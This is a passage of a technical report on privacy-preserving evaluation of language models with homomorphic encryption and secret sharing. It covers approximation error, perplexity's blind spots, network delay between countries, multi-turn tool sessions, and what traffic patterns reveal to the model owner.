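| End of the attention block | 10.12 | 9.91 | 1.14 | 1.08 |

Rotation can't help with SiLU because SiLU acts on each number separately. The prepended tokens alone lower SiLU's largest input from 23.0 to 10.8. They help softmax much less, lowering its largest input from 39.2 to 32.8.

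Smaller values also make bootstrapping more precise. CKKS bootstrapping expects numbers between −1 and 1, so the owner divides the values by the largest one expected and multiplies them back afterwards, which also magnifies the error. This loses about eight bits of precision for a largest value of 310.56, but only one bit for 1.92. Exceeding the expected value does limited damage in bootstrapping. If the owner plans for 8 and a value of 16 appears, the loss is five bits instead of three. Exceeding it in a polynomial can produce a huge number, so the team sets wider safety margins for polynomials.

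### Where the accuracy figures come from

Most papers measure accuracy as perplexity, which is based on the probability that the model gives to each token of an existing text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln P(token i | all earlier tokens)).

A perplexity of 30 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens.

| Source | Model | Test | Ordinary | Approximated | Type of run |
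|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2 Base | WikiText-2, perplexity | 30.63 | 30.66 | not stated |
| Same | GPT-2 Base | Penn Treebank (PTB), perplexity | 53.65 | 54.64 | not stated |
| Same | GPT-2 Base | LAMBADA, perplexity | 55.86 | 55.92 | not stated |
| *Cachemir* | Llama-3-8B | WikiText-2, perplexity per word | 8.83 | 8.83 | almost certainly unencrypted |
| Same | Llama-3-8B | MRPC, accuracy | 71.32% | 71.57% | almost certainly unencrypted |
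| *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* | Llama-2-7B | perplexity | 5.49 | 5.49 | plaintext simulation |
| Same | Llama-3-8B | perplexity | 6.13 | 6.13 | plaintext simulation |

Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they obtained CryptoGen's figures under encryption or by simulating its arithmetic on unencrypted data. Either is possible, since an encrypted run over the WikiText-2 test set, about 245,000 tokens, would take around a week at the speeds in their tests. They call the differences negligible, which is fair for WikiText-2 and LAMBADA, where the gaps are no larger than the ± values they give for ordinary inference. On PTB, however, the gap is 0.99 and the ± value is 0.045. CryptoGen gives the correct token about 1.8% less probability on average than ordinary inference does, and the paper doesn't explain why.

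Cachemir reports figures for its "approximated" model. At 84 seconds per token, an encrypted run over the WikiText-2 test set would take about eight months, so the team must have run the approximations without encryption. That would capture error from the polynomials but not necessarily from CKKS noise.

*Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* describes a simulator that runs the model unencrypted with fixed-point numbers and adds random errors that imitate those of CKKS. With errors of about 2^−9, Llama-3-8B's perplexity rose from 6.13 to 6.33. With errors of 2^−12 it didn't change, so the team chose 12 bits of precision. The baseline runs also seem to include the prepended tokens, in which case the test doesn't measure the tokens' effect.

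The result on MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing, is weaker evidence than it looks. The two accuracies match 291 and 292 correct answers on the 408 validation examples. Combined with the paper's F1 scores, which account for both missed and false positives, they imply 270 correct "yes" answers in both runs and only 21 or 22 correct "no" answers. The model apparently answers "yes" to nearly every pair, so a small error would rarely change its answer.

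### Why perplexity can miss a failure

During a perplexity test, the model always receives the original text as its input. If an error makes it prefer a wrong token at position 50, it still predicts token 51 from the original text. In free generation, it would continue from the wrong token.

Perplexity can also stay the same when the chosen token changes. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 40% to "yes", 39% to "no" and 21% to "maybe", and an error swaps the first two probabilities. If the next word in the test text is "maybe", the perplexity doesn't change, but a model that always picks the top token now picks "no" instead of "yes".

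Averaging also hides rare failures. CryptoGen's perplexity would rise from 30.63 to 30.66 if every correct token became 0.1% less likely, which is harmless. It would rise by the same amount if one correct token in 10,000 became 22,000 times less likely and the rest didn't change. In that case, a 2,000-token answer would have an 18% chance of containing at least one such failure.

### One changed token

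Suppose that, as long as the secure answer still matches the ordinary one, each step has the same probability p of producing a different token. The chance that n tokens are all identical is then

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If approximation error changes each token independently with probability p = 0.001, an answer of n = 2,000 tokens has a 0.999^2000, or 13.5%, chance of staying identical. Half of all answers would differ within the first 693 tokens. For 99% of answers to stay identical, p would have to be about 0.000005.

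The formula assumes that the steps are independent and equally likely to change a token, which is not true in practice. A change is much more likely when two tokens are almost tied, and an error in the cache affects many steps at once. The risk also differs between prompts. If half of the prompts had p = 0 and the other half p = 0.002, the average would still be 0.001, but 51% of the answers would be identical. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor *Cachemir* reports how often a token changes, so 0.001 is only an illustration.

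For sampled text, the comparison makes sense only if both runs use the same random draws. In the earlier example, "yes" has a probability of 66%, "no" 24% and "maybe" 10%, so the boundaries between the tokens are at 0.66 and 0.90. If approximation errors move both boundaries up by 0.001, draws between 0.660 and 0.661 or between 0.900 and 0.901 give a different token, so p is 0.002 for this step.

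Even if a model always picks the top token, an ordinary GPU server may give different answers to the same prompt. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The order can depend on how many other requests the server is processing. An evaluator should measure this variation for the model under test, because we can't expect a secure run to match an ordinary run more closely than two ordinary runs match each other.

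Outputs with different wording can still get the same score. For example, two answers can diverge at the tenth token and both contain a working program. But one wrong digit in an otherwise identical calculation can turn a pass into a fail.

### Errors that stay in the cache

A key-value cache stores each token's keys and values, including any error they had when the protocol stored them. If an out-of-range input corrupts the entries for token 50 of a 2,000-token answer, the model can use those entries when generating all 1,950 later tokens. Recomputing the entries at every step would change the random noise, but the polynomial approximation would produce the same error again.

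Part of the error in earlier tokens carries over to later ones, which add their own. Random errors partly cancel because attention averages over many tokens, but averaging doesn't cancel the errors of an approximation that is always slightly too high.

Longer answers also need more precise attention weights. The weights add up to one, so with 2,000 cached tokens the average weight is 0.0005. An error of 2^−12 (0.00024) is about half of that. If the errors are independent, their combined effect is about 1% of the size of a typical value vector, and it grows with the square root of the length. The published perplexities don't show whether this matters, because none of the papers break them down by text length.

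The prepended tokens in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* also help limit errors. They tend to attract a large share of the attention, and their keys and values contain no encryption noise or polynomial error because the owner computes them in plaintext. CryptoGen's cache refresh doesn't add errors either, since BFV decrypts to exactly the same whole numbers. But if the owner refreshes too late, the whole ciphertext becomes unreadable, and the keys or values of up to 128 tokens are lost.

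### When the next input is a blend of tokens

In CryptoGen and Cachemir, the evaluator picks each token and encrypts its exact vector for the next step, so errors carry over to later steps only through the cache. If the owner picks the token under encryption, as in the method of Rho and colleagues, the selection also adds an error to the next input.

Their method is the cumulative-sum draw described earlier, with a step function in place of the secure comparisons. The function should return 0 for each sum below the draw and 1 for each sum above it. The owner then multiplies each result by one minus the previous result. In the earlier example, with a draw of 0.72, this leaves a single 1 at "no".

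A polynomial can't jump from 0 to 1, so it returns a value in between when a sum is close to the draw. Suppose it returns 0.1, 0.98 and 1 for the three sums. The weights are then 0.1 for "yes", 0.88 for "no" and 0.02 for "maybe", and the next input is a blend of the three words. The sharpening polynomial described earlier, 3x² − 2x³, improves the weights to 0.03, 0.96 and 0.001. Rho and colleagues prove that no polynomial can remove the error completely.

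The worst cases occur when the random draw falls among many unlikely tokens whose cumulative sums are almost equal. In one example, the weights added up to 3.96 instead of 1. Sharpening reduced the total to 1.05, but the two largest weights were 0.44 and 0.40, so the model still received a mixture of two tokens. The user, who decrypts the weights and picks the largest, would still see an ordinary word.

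These blends can ruin a long text. In the experiments, some answers began normally and then repeated the token "MS" endlessly. Perplexity is a poor way to detect this failure because repetition is easy to predict. One collapsed text had a perplexity of only 12.67.

The other remedy, reordering the vocabulary, makes the blends less harmful. In Llama-2-7B's original order, "connection" is between the German word "zurück" and "Active". Rho and colleagues treat the ordering as a travelling salesman problem, in which the distance between two tokens is the difference in direction between their vectors. They solve it approximately by always moving to the most similar token left. Afterwards, "connection" is between "Connection" and "connect", so a blend still has roughly the right meaning. The new order doesn't change any token's probability.

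The experiment used Llama-2-7B with the prompt "Please introduce yourself", generating 100 texts of 1,500 tokens for each of three random seeds. GPT-4 scored how much of each text was incoherent, from 0 (at most a fifth) to 4 (at least four fifths). All runs were unencrypted and used the approximate step function instead of the exact one.

| Method | Collapsed texts | Incoherence score | Collapsed after 60 steps of fine-tuning | Score after fine-tuning |
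|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither remedy | 19.0% | 1.54 | 0.7% | 0.65 |
| Sharpening only | 12.0% | 1.19 | 0.3% | 0.50 |
| Reordering only | 10.3% | 1.28 | 2.0% | 0.66 |
| Both | 8.3% | 0.90 | 0.3% | 0.45 |
| Exact sampling | 0% | 0.64 | 0% | 0.47 |

Even with both remedies, one text in 12 collapsed. If the risk per token stays constant, this would rise to about 11% for 2,000 tokens and 37% for 8,000. Fine-tuning almost eliminates the problem, but it changes the model, so an evaluator would no longer be testing the original. Letting the evaluator choose the tokens is safer, as long as the owner accepts that the evaluator will see the logits.

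### Testing whether the scores are equivalent

To show that a secure run gives the same scores, the evaluator could run the same prompts with and without secure computation, use the same grader for all the answers, and decide in advance how large a difference in scores to accept. The result supports equivalence only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough, because a test with 20 prompts would rarely find one.

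Suppose the limit is five percentage points and the evaluator runs 340 prompts. If 34 of them change between pass and fail, 17 in each direction, the difference is zero and the 90% confidence interval is about ±2.8 points, which is within the limit. If 170 change, 85 in each direction, the difference is still zero, but the interval is ±6.3 points and the test fails. Comparing only the two totals, as in the MRPC comparison, would not distinguish these two cases. Running the same test between two ordinary runs would show how many of the changes come from normal variation.

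At the speeds reported for Cachemir, 340 long answers would take more than two years on one GPU. It is more practical to run the full comparison with a plaintext simulator and check the simulator against a few hundred encrypted steps on the same text. At 84 seconds per step, 200 steps would take less than five hours. The model owner would have to run the simulator, which needs the weights, on public prompts that resemble the secret ones. These prompts should include unusual inputs, because the simulator can detect an out-of-range value only if the test text produces one.

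## Running the protocol between two countries

Most of the timings so far come from machines close together, or from test networks whose speed and delay the researchers chose. In an evaluation between two countries, the evaluator would probably keep its prompts and decryption keys in its own country, and the model owner would keep the weights in its own. Every round of the protocol would then send messages across a border, and often across an ocean.

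### Delay between capitals

A signal in glass fibre travels at about two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. *Optical Wireless Satellite Networks versus Optical Fiber Terrestrial Networks* (2021) gives a speed of 204,288 km per second for a common long-distance fibre. Washington and Beijing are about 11,150 km apart along the Earth's surface, so a message in ordinary fibre takes at least 55 ms one way, or 109 ms for a round trip.

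Cables don't follow the shortest line, and routers add some delay. *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (Bozkurt, Aqeel and colleagues, 2018) cites a rule of thumb that multiplies the straight-line time by 2.1. For Washington and Beijing this gives a round trip of 229 ms. That agrees well with the 200 to 250 ms that *CLM Chowder* (Madory, 2025) reports from Shanghai to Google's data centres in North America, with daily peaks at busy times.

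The rule predicts 122 ms between London and Virginia, which is too high. In *London, UK → Ashburn, USA RTT* (2026), the network operator Hatsnet reports an average of 71 ms from its own measurements; the minimum in fibre is 58 ms. Microsoft gives a median of 79 ms between its data centres in the two regions for June 2025. Between Virginia and Hong Kong, Hatsnet's *Ashburn, USA → Hong Kong RTT* (2026) gives 189 ms and Microsoft gives 215 ms.

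At 100 rounds per layer, a 32-layer model needs 3,200 rounds per token. The next table gives the time the parties spend waiting for messages, excluding computation.

| One-way delay | Example | Wait per token | Wait for 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | Same data centre | 0.3 s | 11 minutes |
| 0.5 ms | Two data centres in one city | 1.6 s | 53 minutes |
| 10 ms | London to western Switzerland | 32 s | 18 hours |
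| 37.5 ms | London to Virginia | 2 minutes | 2.8 days |
| 55 ms | Washington to Beijing, fibre minimum | 2.9 minutes | 4.0 days |
| 75 ms | London to California | 4 minutes | 5.6 days |
| 112.5 ms | Washington to Beijing, typical | 6 minutes | 8.3 days |

The table assumes 100 rounds per layer, which is fairly low for hybrid protocols. The timings for drafting several tokens at once implied about 420 rounds per layer, and BOLT's count for a full pass works out to 876 per layer. Their waiting time would be four to nine times what the table shows.

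Hollow-core fibre, which guides light through air instead of glass, could eventually shorten the minimum round trip. Physics World reports that it carries signals 45% faster, which would cut the minimum between Washington and Beijing from 109 ms to 75 ms. According to the Fiber Broadband Association's *Microsoft Scales Up Hollow Core Fiber Production* (2026), however, companies have so far used small amounts of it over short distances, and Microsoft's larger production is for its own data centres.

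### A petabyte for a million tokens

At 1 GB of traffic per token, a million tokens (500 answers of 2,000 tokens) would require a petabyte of traffic. A fully used 10 Gbps link would take a little over nine days to carry it. The actual traffic per token could be well above or below 1 GB. PUMA sends about 0.22 GB for each token it processes. SIGMA sends less online, but with a key-value cache it would also use 2.8 to 8.4 GB of keys per token.

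A single answer uses a 10 Gbps link between Washington and Beijing only about 0.2% of the time. A gigabyte spread over 3,200 rounds is about 0.3 MB per round, which takes 0.25 ms to send and then 112.5 ms to arrive. Filling the link would take about 450 prompts running in parallel.

Suppose the evaluator runs all 500 prompts at once. If they move in lockstep, the formula gives 9.3 days of sending plus 8.3 days of waiting, or almost 18 days. If the software staggers the prompts so that some send while others wait, the total falls towards nine days. Running them one after another would mean more than 11 years of waiting.

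Lost packets lengthen the wait. A 0.3 MB message consists of about 200 packets, and at a loss rate of 1%, nearly nine messages in ten lose at least one. The receiver must then report the gap and the sender must resend the packet, so the round takes three one-way delays instead of one. This would raise the wait per token between Washington and Beijing from 6 minutes to about 17. The parties could avoid most of these delays by sending redundant data with every message or by renting a dedicated line.

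Transatlantic research networks have the capacity for the protocol's traffic. Internet2 (2026), the American research network, reports that a link between New York and London has grown from 100 to 400 Gbps. ESnet's *Trans-Atlantic Milestone* reports a total of 2.7 terabits per second across the transatlantic circuits of the US Energy Department's science network. At 400 Gbps, transferring a petabyte would take under six hours, though an evaluation would have to share the link with other users.

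Connections to mainland China have been much worse. Zhu, Man and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Transnational Internet Performance and the Great Bottleneck of China*, tested more than 400 pairs of machines inside and outside the country over 53 days in 2019. They found slowdowns in 79% of the pairs, and more than 70% fell below 1 Mbps for over five hours a day. At that speed, a gigabyte takes more than two hours to send. The slowdowns affected data entering China. Data leaving the country moved quickly, but that doesn't help a protocol in which both parties send similar amounts, because each round has to wait for the slower direction.

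These measurements of the public internet are seven years old, and a state-sponsored evaluation could rent a private line. Three state-owned carriers provided 98.5% of China's international bandwidth, according to Zhu and colleagues, so one of them would probably operate the Chinese end of that line. Zhu and colleagues also found that Hong Kong didn't have the problem.

### Tests over real and simulated distances

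In *Federated Inference*, Seo, Catak and colleagues (2026) ran a secret-sharing protocol between real data centres on different continents. They used CrypTen with three parties on small rented Amazon servers, and tested two image classifiers, the very small LeNet and the larger ResNet-18. The table shows the time for one image.

| Location of the three parties | Round trip | Bandwidth | LeNet (s) | ResNet-18 (s) |
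|---|---|---|---|---|
| One zone in Stockholm | 0.2 ms | 4.9 Gbps | 0.31 | 6.16 |
| Different zones in Stockholm | 1.16 ms | 4.9 Gbps | 0.59 | 7.11 |
| London, Paris and Stockholm | 6–32 ms | 0.9–2.7 Gbps | 9.13 | 43.88 |
| Seoul and Stockholm | about 250 ms | about 120 Mbps | 72.67 | 309.91 |
| South Africa, Sweden and South Korea | 170–295 ms | 95–180 Mbps | 83.62 | 365.97 |

Seo and colleagues don't separate the effects of delay and bandwidth, but their figures allow an estimate. The two Stockholm settings have the same bandwidth, and their one-way delays differ by 0.48 ms. LeNet takes 0.28 seconds longer in the second, which implies that it waits for about 580 one-way delays. Between Seoul and Stockholm, where the one-way delay is 125 ms, 580 delays would take 72.5 seconds, almost exactly the measured time. Nearly all of LeNet's slowdown therefore comes from network delay.

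The same calculation gives ResNet-18 about 2,000 delays, which account for roughly 250 of its 310 seconds. The remaining time would be enough to send about 0.8 GB at 120 Mbps. Faster processors would barely have helped, even though these servers had only two virtual processors and 1 GB of memory each.

Other papers use "wide-area network" for very different distances. *FuseFSS* projects its online times for a wide-area network with 400 MB/s of bandwidth and a delay of 4 ms, in which light travels only about 800 km through fibre. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) simulates in software a 100 Mbps connection between servers with a round trip of 40 ms, about half the delay between London and Virginia. *DegreeSpar* (2026) reports that compressing the image model ViT-B cuts its time from 1,144 to 366 seconds in a wide-area test. Accuracy falls from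 81.40% to 81.24%, but an evaluator would be testing a slightly different model.

Li and colleagues' conference slides list a bandwidth of 1,000 Mbps and a one-way delay of 10 ms for their tests with draft tokens. That delay is about a quarter of the delay between London and Virginia. The slower network in their paper, with 400 Mbps and 40 ms, is closest to a transatlantic link, and the timings there imply that one secure pass of Vicuna-7B with four tokens takes almost 11 minutes. Li and colleagues probably simulated these connections, since the bandwidths and delays are round numbers. Seo and colleagues measured real links, but without a language model. Neither test covers a long answer generated between two countries.

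### Which protocols tolerate distance

The protocol families differ mainly in how often one party has to wait for the other. The next table compares the waiting time for one token in a 32-layer model. The times exclude computation and data transfer, and two rows cover only part of the work.

| Protocol | One-way delays per token | London–Virginia | Washington–Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing, 100 rounds per layer | 3,200 | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
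| Hybrid, 420 rounds per layer | 13,440 | 8 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Function secret sharing, search for the largest score in softmax only | at least 288 | 11 s | 32 s |
| Garbled circuits, nonlinear functions only | about 256 | 10 s | 29 s |
| FHE, evaluator picks the token | 2 | 0.08 s | 0.2 s |

Function secret sharing reduces the waiting because each comparison needs only one exchange of masked numbers. For 500 scores, the search takes nine levels and therefore at least nine rounds per layer, compared with 54 under CipherGPT's six-round comparison. The dealer sends the keys in one long stream before the evaluation, so their delivery time depends on bandwidth and hardly on network delay. At the earlier estimate of 12 TB per answer, sending one party its keys for 500 answers would take about eight weeks at 10 Gbps.

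With garbled circuits, one party sends the whole scrambled circuit in a single message, so the number of exchanges doesn't depend on how complicated the function is. Assuming two messages for each of the four nonlinear operations in a layer, a token needs 256 one-way delays. This figure excludes the exchanges for the matrix products, as does the one in the table. Garbled circuits also generate a lot of traffic. A standard one takes 32 bytes for each AND gate, or about 2 KB to compare two 64-bit numbers. Multiplying two such numbers takes about 4,000 gates and 130 KB, so multiplying by all seven billion weights would take roughly 900 TB per token. Garbled circuits are therefore practical only for the nonlinear functions.

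Distance hardly matters under FHE. Cachemir uses about 14 MB of communication per token, so a million tokens would need about 14 TB, which a 10 Gbps link carries in a little over three hours. If the owner picks the tokens under encryption, as in AR-HE, the whole answer takes one round trip.

Whether FHE is faster overall depends on which of its timings is right. Cachemir reports 84 seconds per decoding step, which is how long 3,200 rounds take at a one-way delay of 26 ms, so FHE would be faster between London and Virginia. With the 490 seconds from the rerun by Yu and colleagues, FHE would be faster only above 153 ms, which is longer than the typical delay between Washington and Beijing. Batching also favours the interactive protocols, because hundreds of prompts can share the same rounds.

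### Moving the servers closer together

The parties could avoid the delay by putting both servers in one building. At a round trip of 0.2 ms, 3,200 rounds take a third of a second. But secure computation protects secrets only from someone who sees the messages or controls one of the machines. In a hybrid protocol, the owner's server holds the weights in readable form and the evaluator's server holds the prompts and the decryption key, so someone who can open both machines can get all of this.

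If the building belongs to the model owner, the evaluator has to leave its prompts in a place the owner controls. The evaluator could seal its server, watch it with cameras and wipe it afterwards, but the secrecy of the prompts would then depend on those measures as well as on the cryptography. If the building belongs to the evaluator, the owner has to send its weights abroad, which a government might forbid for an advanced model.

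If the servers are in a building in a third country, neither party controls the site, but the host has physical access to both servers. Like a dealer from a third country, the host might want the weights for itself, and one party might bribe or pressure it. Both parties could post their own guards, and the owner could bring the weights on encrypted disks and destroy them after the test.

Such a building also makes secure computation less necessary. If both sides trust it to protect two servers, they could run the model there without encryption and finish in minutes. Secure computation would still add protection, because an intruder who got into only the owner's server would not learn the prompts.

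Moving only one party's servers saves little time. Microsoft's median round-trip time between Virginia and Hong Kong is 215 ms. Moving the American servers to Switzerland would reduce it to 182 ms, and moving the Hong Kong servers to Japan instead would reduce it to about 165 ms.

Placing only a helper in a third country doesn't shorten the rounds either. When all three parties exchange messages in every round, the slowest link determines how long each round takes. The test by Seo and colleagues across Europe is consistent with this. Their longest round trip was 32 ms, and half of that, 16 ms, multiplied by LeNet's 580 delays gives 9.3 seconds. They measured 9.1. A dealer who only delivers keys in advance can be anywhere with enough bandwidth.

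### What an observer of the link can learn

Ordinary network encryption hides the content of the messages from a cable operator or an intelligence service, but not their size and timing. In secure computation, size and timing follow directly from the dimensions of the model and the length of the text. *FuseFSS* proves its security with "explicit shape leakage", meaning the proof treats such dimensions as public.

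Under PUMA, for example, each party sends 8 bytes for every entry of a query vector. An observer who knows the protocol and sees a message of 32,768 bytes can divide by eight to get 4,096, the length of LLaMA-7B's vectors. The observer can also find the number of layers by counting how often the pattern repeats within one token. Network encryption doesn't hide these sizes, because it adds only a few bytes and the amount is predictable. A model owner that agreed to reveal its architecture to the evaluator would therefore also reveal it to anyone who can monitor the cable.

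The traffic also reveals the length of the texts. Under PUMA, a first burst of 110 GB implies a prompt of about 500 tokens, and the number of decoding steps gives the length of the answer. An outside observer could use these lengths to estimate how many prompts the model refused, just as the model owner could. FHE reveals less. The observer sees one upload, a pause and one download for each token, always of the same size. Under AR-HE, the observer sees only one upload, one pause and one download for the whole answer.

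The parties can hide these patterns by sending data at a constant rate and filling the gaps with random bytes. At 1 Gbps, a 0.3 MB message takes 2.5 ms to send. This adds up to 8 seconds per token, on top of the six minutes already spent waiting between Washington and Beijing. The prefill slows down more, since sending 110 GB takes about 15 minutes at that rate. To hide when the evaluation starts and ends, the stream has to begin well before the first prompt and continue after the last answer. It totals about 11 TB a day in each direction, which a rented line can carry easily but the public connections that Zhu and colleagues measured could not.

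## Dialogue over several turns and calls to tools

In many tests, the evaluator gives the model a task and some tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and the model works through dozens of turns instead of writing one long answer. In a secure version of such a test, the parties have to keep hidden state between turns, and the model has to read a lot of tool output.

### One session, message by message

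*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes the usual steps of a tool call. The model receives a list of tools. When it needs one, it writes structured text, usually in JSON or XML, with the name of a function and its parameters. The program around the model runs the function and adds the result to the model's context, and the model either answers or makes another call.

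Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether a model can find the fault in a small server program. The table shows the session under FHE, in which the evaluator chooses the tokens and runs the tools.

| Step | What the evaluator does | What the model owner sees | What needs encrypting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening message with the task and tool list | Writes it | Its length | The vector of every token |
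| Model asks to open a log file | Decrypts the scores, picks each token, reads the request | One upload and one download per token | The vector of each chosen token |
| Tool runs | Opens the file on its own machine | A pause | Nothing |
| Log file goes to the model | Sends it | Its length | The vector of every token in the log |
| Model continues | Picks and reads each token | One upload and one download per token | The vector of each chosen token |

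The evaluator never has to re-encrypt earlier text. Under secret sharing the steps are the same, except that the evaluator splits each vector into shares.

If the owner wants to add its own instructions to the model, it can process them in the clear before the evaluator's first message arrives, like the public part of a split prompt. This works only at the start, because everything after the first secret token has to stay encrypted, even a public manual that the evaluator pastes in later.

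### The cache between turns

With FHE, the owner stores the cache as ciphertexts under the evaluator's key. Stored ciphertexts don't gain noise or lose levels, so the evaluator can disconnect overnight and continue the next day with the same key. CryptoGen works the same way between turns, but its cache refresh requires the evaluator to be online. With secret sharing, each party stores its own share of the cache. If one party loses its share, the parties have to process the whole conversation again.

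*Cachemir* reports a cache of 17 GB per 1,024 tokens, which alone would fill an A100 after about 4,800 tokens. Secret shares take less space. LLaMA-7B caches 262,144 numbers per token, and a PUMA party stores two pieces of each number, which take 4.2 MB, about a quarter of what Cachemir needs.

### Reading a tool result

The model generates its own tokens one at a time, but a tool result arrives complete, so the parties can process many of its tokens in one pass. In *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, the prefill for 128 encrypted tokens took 85 seconds, and each generated token took 33 seconds. Generating 128 tokens therefore takes 70 minutes, about 50 times as long as processing them as input. At these rates, processing a 2,000-token log file in 16 blocks would take about 23 minutes, while generating 2,000 tokens would take 18 hours.

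The reading time is probably optimistic, because the 85 seconds apply to a mostly public context. In a secret session, almost the whole cache is encrypted by the second or third turn.

Reading tokens in blocks helps interactive protocols even more, because all tokens in a pass share the same rounds. With 100 rounds per layer between Washington and Beijing, the parties would wait about six minutes to read a 2,000-token log and more than eight days to generate 2,000 tokens. Under PUMA, they would also have to send about 440 GB to read the log, which would take another six minutes at 10 Gbps.

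Cachemir doesn't have this advantage, since it seems to process prompt tokens one at a time. *Cachemir* concedes that its prefill is suboptimal but calls the overhead negligible when spread over the generated tokens. That is reasonable for a short prompt, but in an agent task, tool results can easily contain more tokens than the model writes.

CryptoGen has a different problem because it stores everything after the opening prompt in rows. By the linear estimate from Zhang and colleagues' timings, a 2,000-token log stored this way would add 250 seconds per block to the time for each later token, or 50 minutes across GPT-2's 12 blocks. Storing each tool result as a new set of columns could reduce the added time about 13-fold, but the published protocol doesn't include a way to do this.

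### A task with 20 tool calls

Suppose the opening message has 1,000 tokens and the model makes 20 tool calls. It writes 250 tokens for each call, gets 1,000 tokens back each time, and finishes with a 1,000-token report. In total, the model reads 21,000 tokens and writes 6,000.

| Rate | Reading 21,000 tokens | Writing 6,000 tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, 85 s per 128 tokens read, 33 s per token written | 4 hours | 55 hours | 2.5 days |
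| *Cachemir*, 84 s per token read or written | 20 days | 6 days | 26 days |
| Secret sharing, London–Virginia, 100 rounds per layer, waiting only | 42 minutes | 8.3 days | 8.4 days |

These are lower estimates, since nobody has measured any of the rates on a context this long. Llama-2-7B accepts only 4,096 tokens, so the first row applies its speed to a session too long for the model. With Cachemir, the cache would grow to about 450 GB by the end of the session.

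The first row also depends on keeping the cache between turns. Many ordinary programs send the whole conversation to the model again after every tool call. Here the model would then have to read about 284,000 tokens instead of 21,000, which would take 52 hours instead of four.

### Dropping or summarizing old context

Agent programs often delete old tool results when the context gets too long. The evaluator can read the text, so it can choose what to delete and tell the owner which cache positions to drop. But those positions may not line up with the ciphertexts in which the owner stores the cache. In Cachemir, a key ciphertext holds eight tokens, while a value ciphertext holds part of the data for up to 1,024 tokens. If the owner drops the oldest 512 of 1,024 tokens, it can delete half of the key ciphertexts but none of the value ciphertexts, so it frees only a quarter of the memory.

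The remaining entries also contain traces of the deleted text, because the model computed them while that text was in the context. To match an ordinary agent program, the model would have to reread the remaining text. At 85 seconds per 128 tokens, rereading 13,000 tokens would take about 2.4 hours.

*MPCache* (2025) proposes evicting cache entries within MPC to reduce running time and traffic. It attributes most of the running time of MPC-based inference to attention, and notes that eviction methods designed for ordinary inference don't suit MPC. An evaluator who used MPCache would be testing a model whose cache differs from that of the model customers get, and would need to check that eviction doesn't change the scores.

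A summary takes longer to produce. Writing 500 tokens at 33 seconds each takes 4.6 hours, although reading them back takes only six minutes. Under FHE, summarizing mainly saves memory, because the time per step hardly depends on the length of the text. In CryptoGen, where attention to old tokens takes most of the time, it could also save time.

State-space models avoid a growing cache by keeping a hidden state of fixed size. In *FESC*, a 12-layer model of this kind processed 2,048 tokens in 77.3 minutes on one A100 and 36 minutes on four. However, the system doesn't generate text, and an evaluator can't replace the owner's transformer with another kind of model.

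### Where to run the tools

The simplest place to run the tools is the evaluator's sandbox, an isolated machine where the model's commands can't do harm. The evaluator already reads the model's output, so running the commands there reveals nothing new to either side except the length of the pause while they run. The test files and the correct solution also stay secret from the model's owner. However, the owner has to trust the evaluator to contain whatever the model does. The evaluator also can't use the owner's private tools, such as its search engine, so the test may understate what the finished product can do.

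If the tools run at the model owner's site, the owner has to see each command in readable form. A command that opens a particular file or searches for a particular chemical can reveal the test question. The owner could also change the results. Supplying the results as plaintext saves hardly any computation, because they follow secret text.

In principle, the parties could run the tools inside the secure computation, so that neither sees the commands or the results. This can work for small, fixed functions, such as multiplying two numbers. It is impractical for general programs for several reasons:

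- The parties don't know which instruction comes next, so every step has to include the circuits for all possible instructions and secretly select one result. Suppose a step needed only the 130 KB of garbled circuit for one 64-bit multiplication. A program that runs for one second on an ordinary processor, at three billion instructions per second, would then need 390 TB. Sending that at 10 Gbps takes 3.6 days.
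- The address of each memory access must stay secret too. The direct way is to scan the whole memory, which for 1 GB takes about 8.6 billion AND gates and 275 GB of traffic for a single read. Oblivious RAM, a technique that keeps reshuffling the stored data, needs far less but still replaces each read with many.
- The running time can reveal the data, so the parties have to run every program up to a fixed limit.
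- Many tools need the outside world. A website or a test server can't respond to a request that it can't read.

### What the rhythm of a session reveals

The security theorem in *FESC* lists what the server learns: the sequence lengths and other public dimensions, the sizes and timing of the messages, and whether the protocol stopped early. This is only a few numbers for a single prompt, but in a session with tools the server gets a new set at every turn.

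A 40-token output, followed by a pause of a fraction of a second and a 3,000-token upload, suggests that the model asked to read a file. A 400-token output, a 90-second pause and a 30-token upload suggest that it wrote a program and ran it. If a session ends after three turns when others last 30, the model may have refused. The owner can collect the same patterns from ordinary customers' agents, whose text it can see, and use them to guess what kind of test is under way.

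The owner also has the weights, so it can run candidate tasks without encryption and compare the lengths. Files in a fixed sandbox have the same length every time. If the evaluator took a task from a public collection, a sequence of 20 result lengths would probably be enough to identify the task.

Research on ordinary encrypted services shows how much an outsider can learn from traffic patterns. *Whisper Leak* (2025) infers the topic of a prompt from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reviews several more attacks. One inferred the topic of 53% of responses and reconstructed 27% of them. Another identified which agent produced the traffic, with an F1 score of 0.866 out of 1. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) studies whether an observer can infer the task that several agents are working on together. According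 to *Detecting Shadow AI*, such tasks are detectable "even from a single agent's traffic".

The attack that reconstructed responses does not carry over to secure computation, because it relies on longer words making larger packets, and a secure protocol sends the same number of bytes for every token. The numbers of tokens, turns and pauses remain visible. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) notes that major providers already send tokens in groups and pad the packets, but this defends against outsiders, whereas in an evaluation the pattern should be hidden from the provider.

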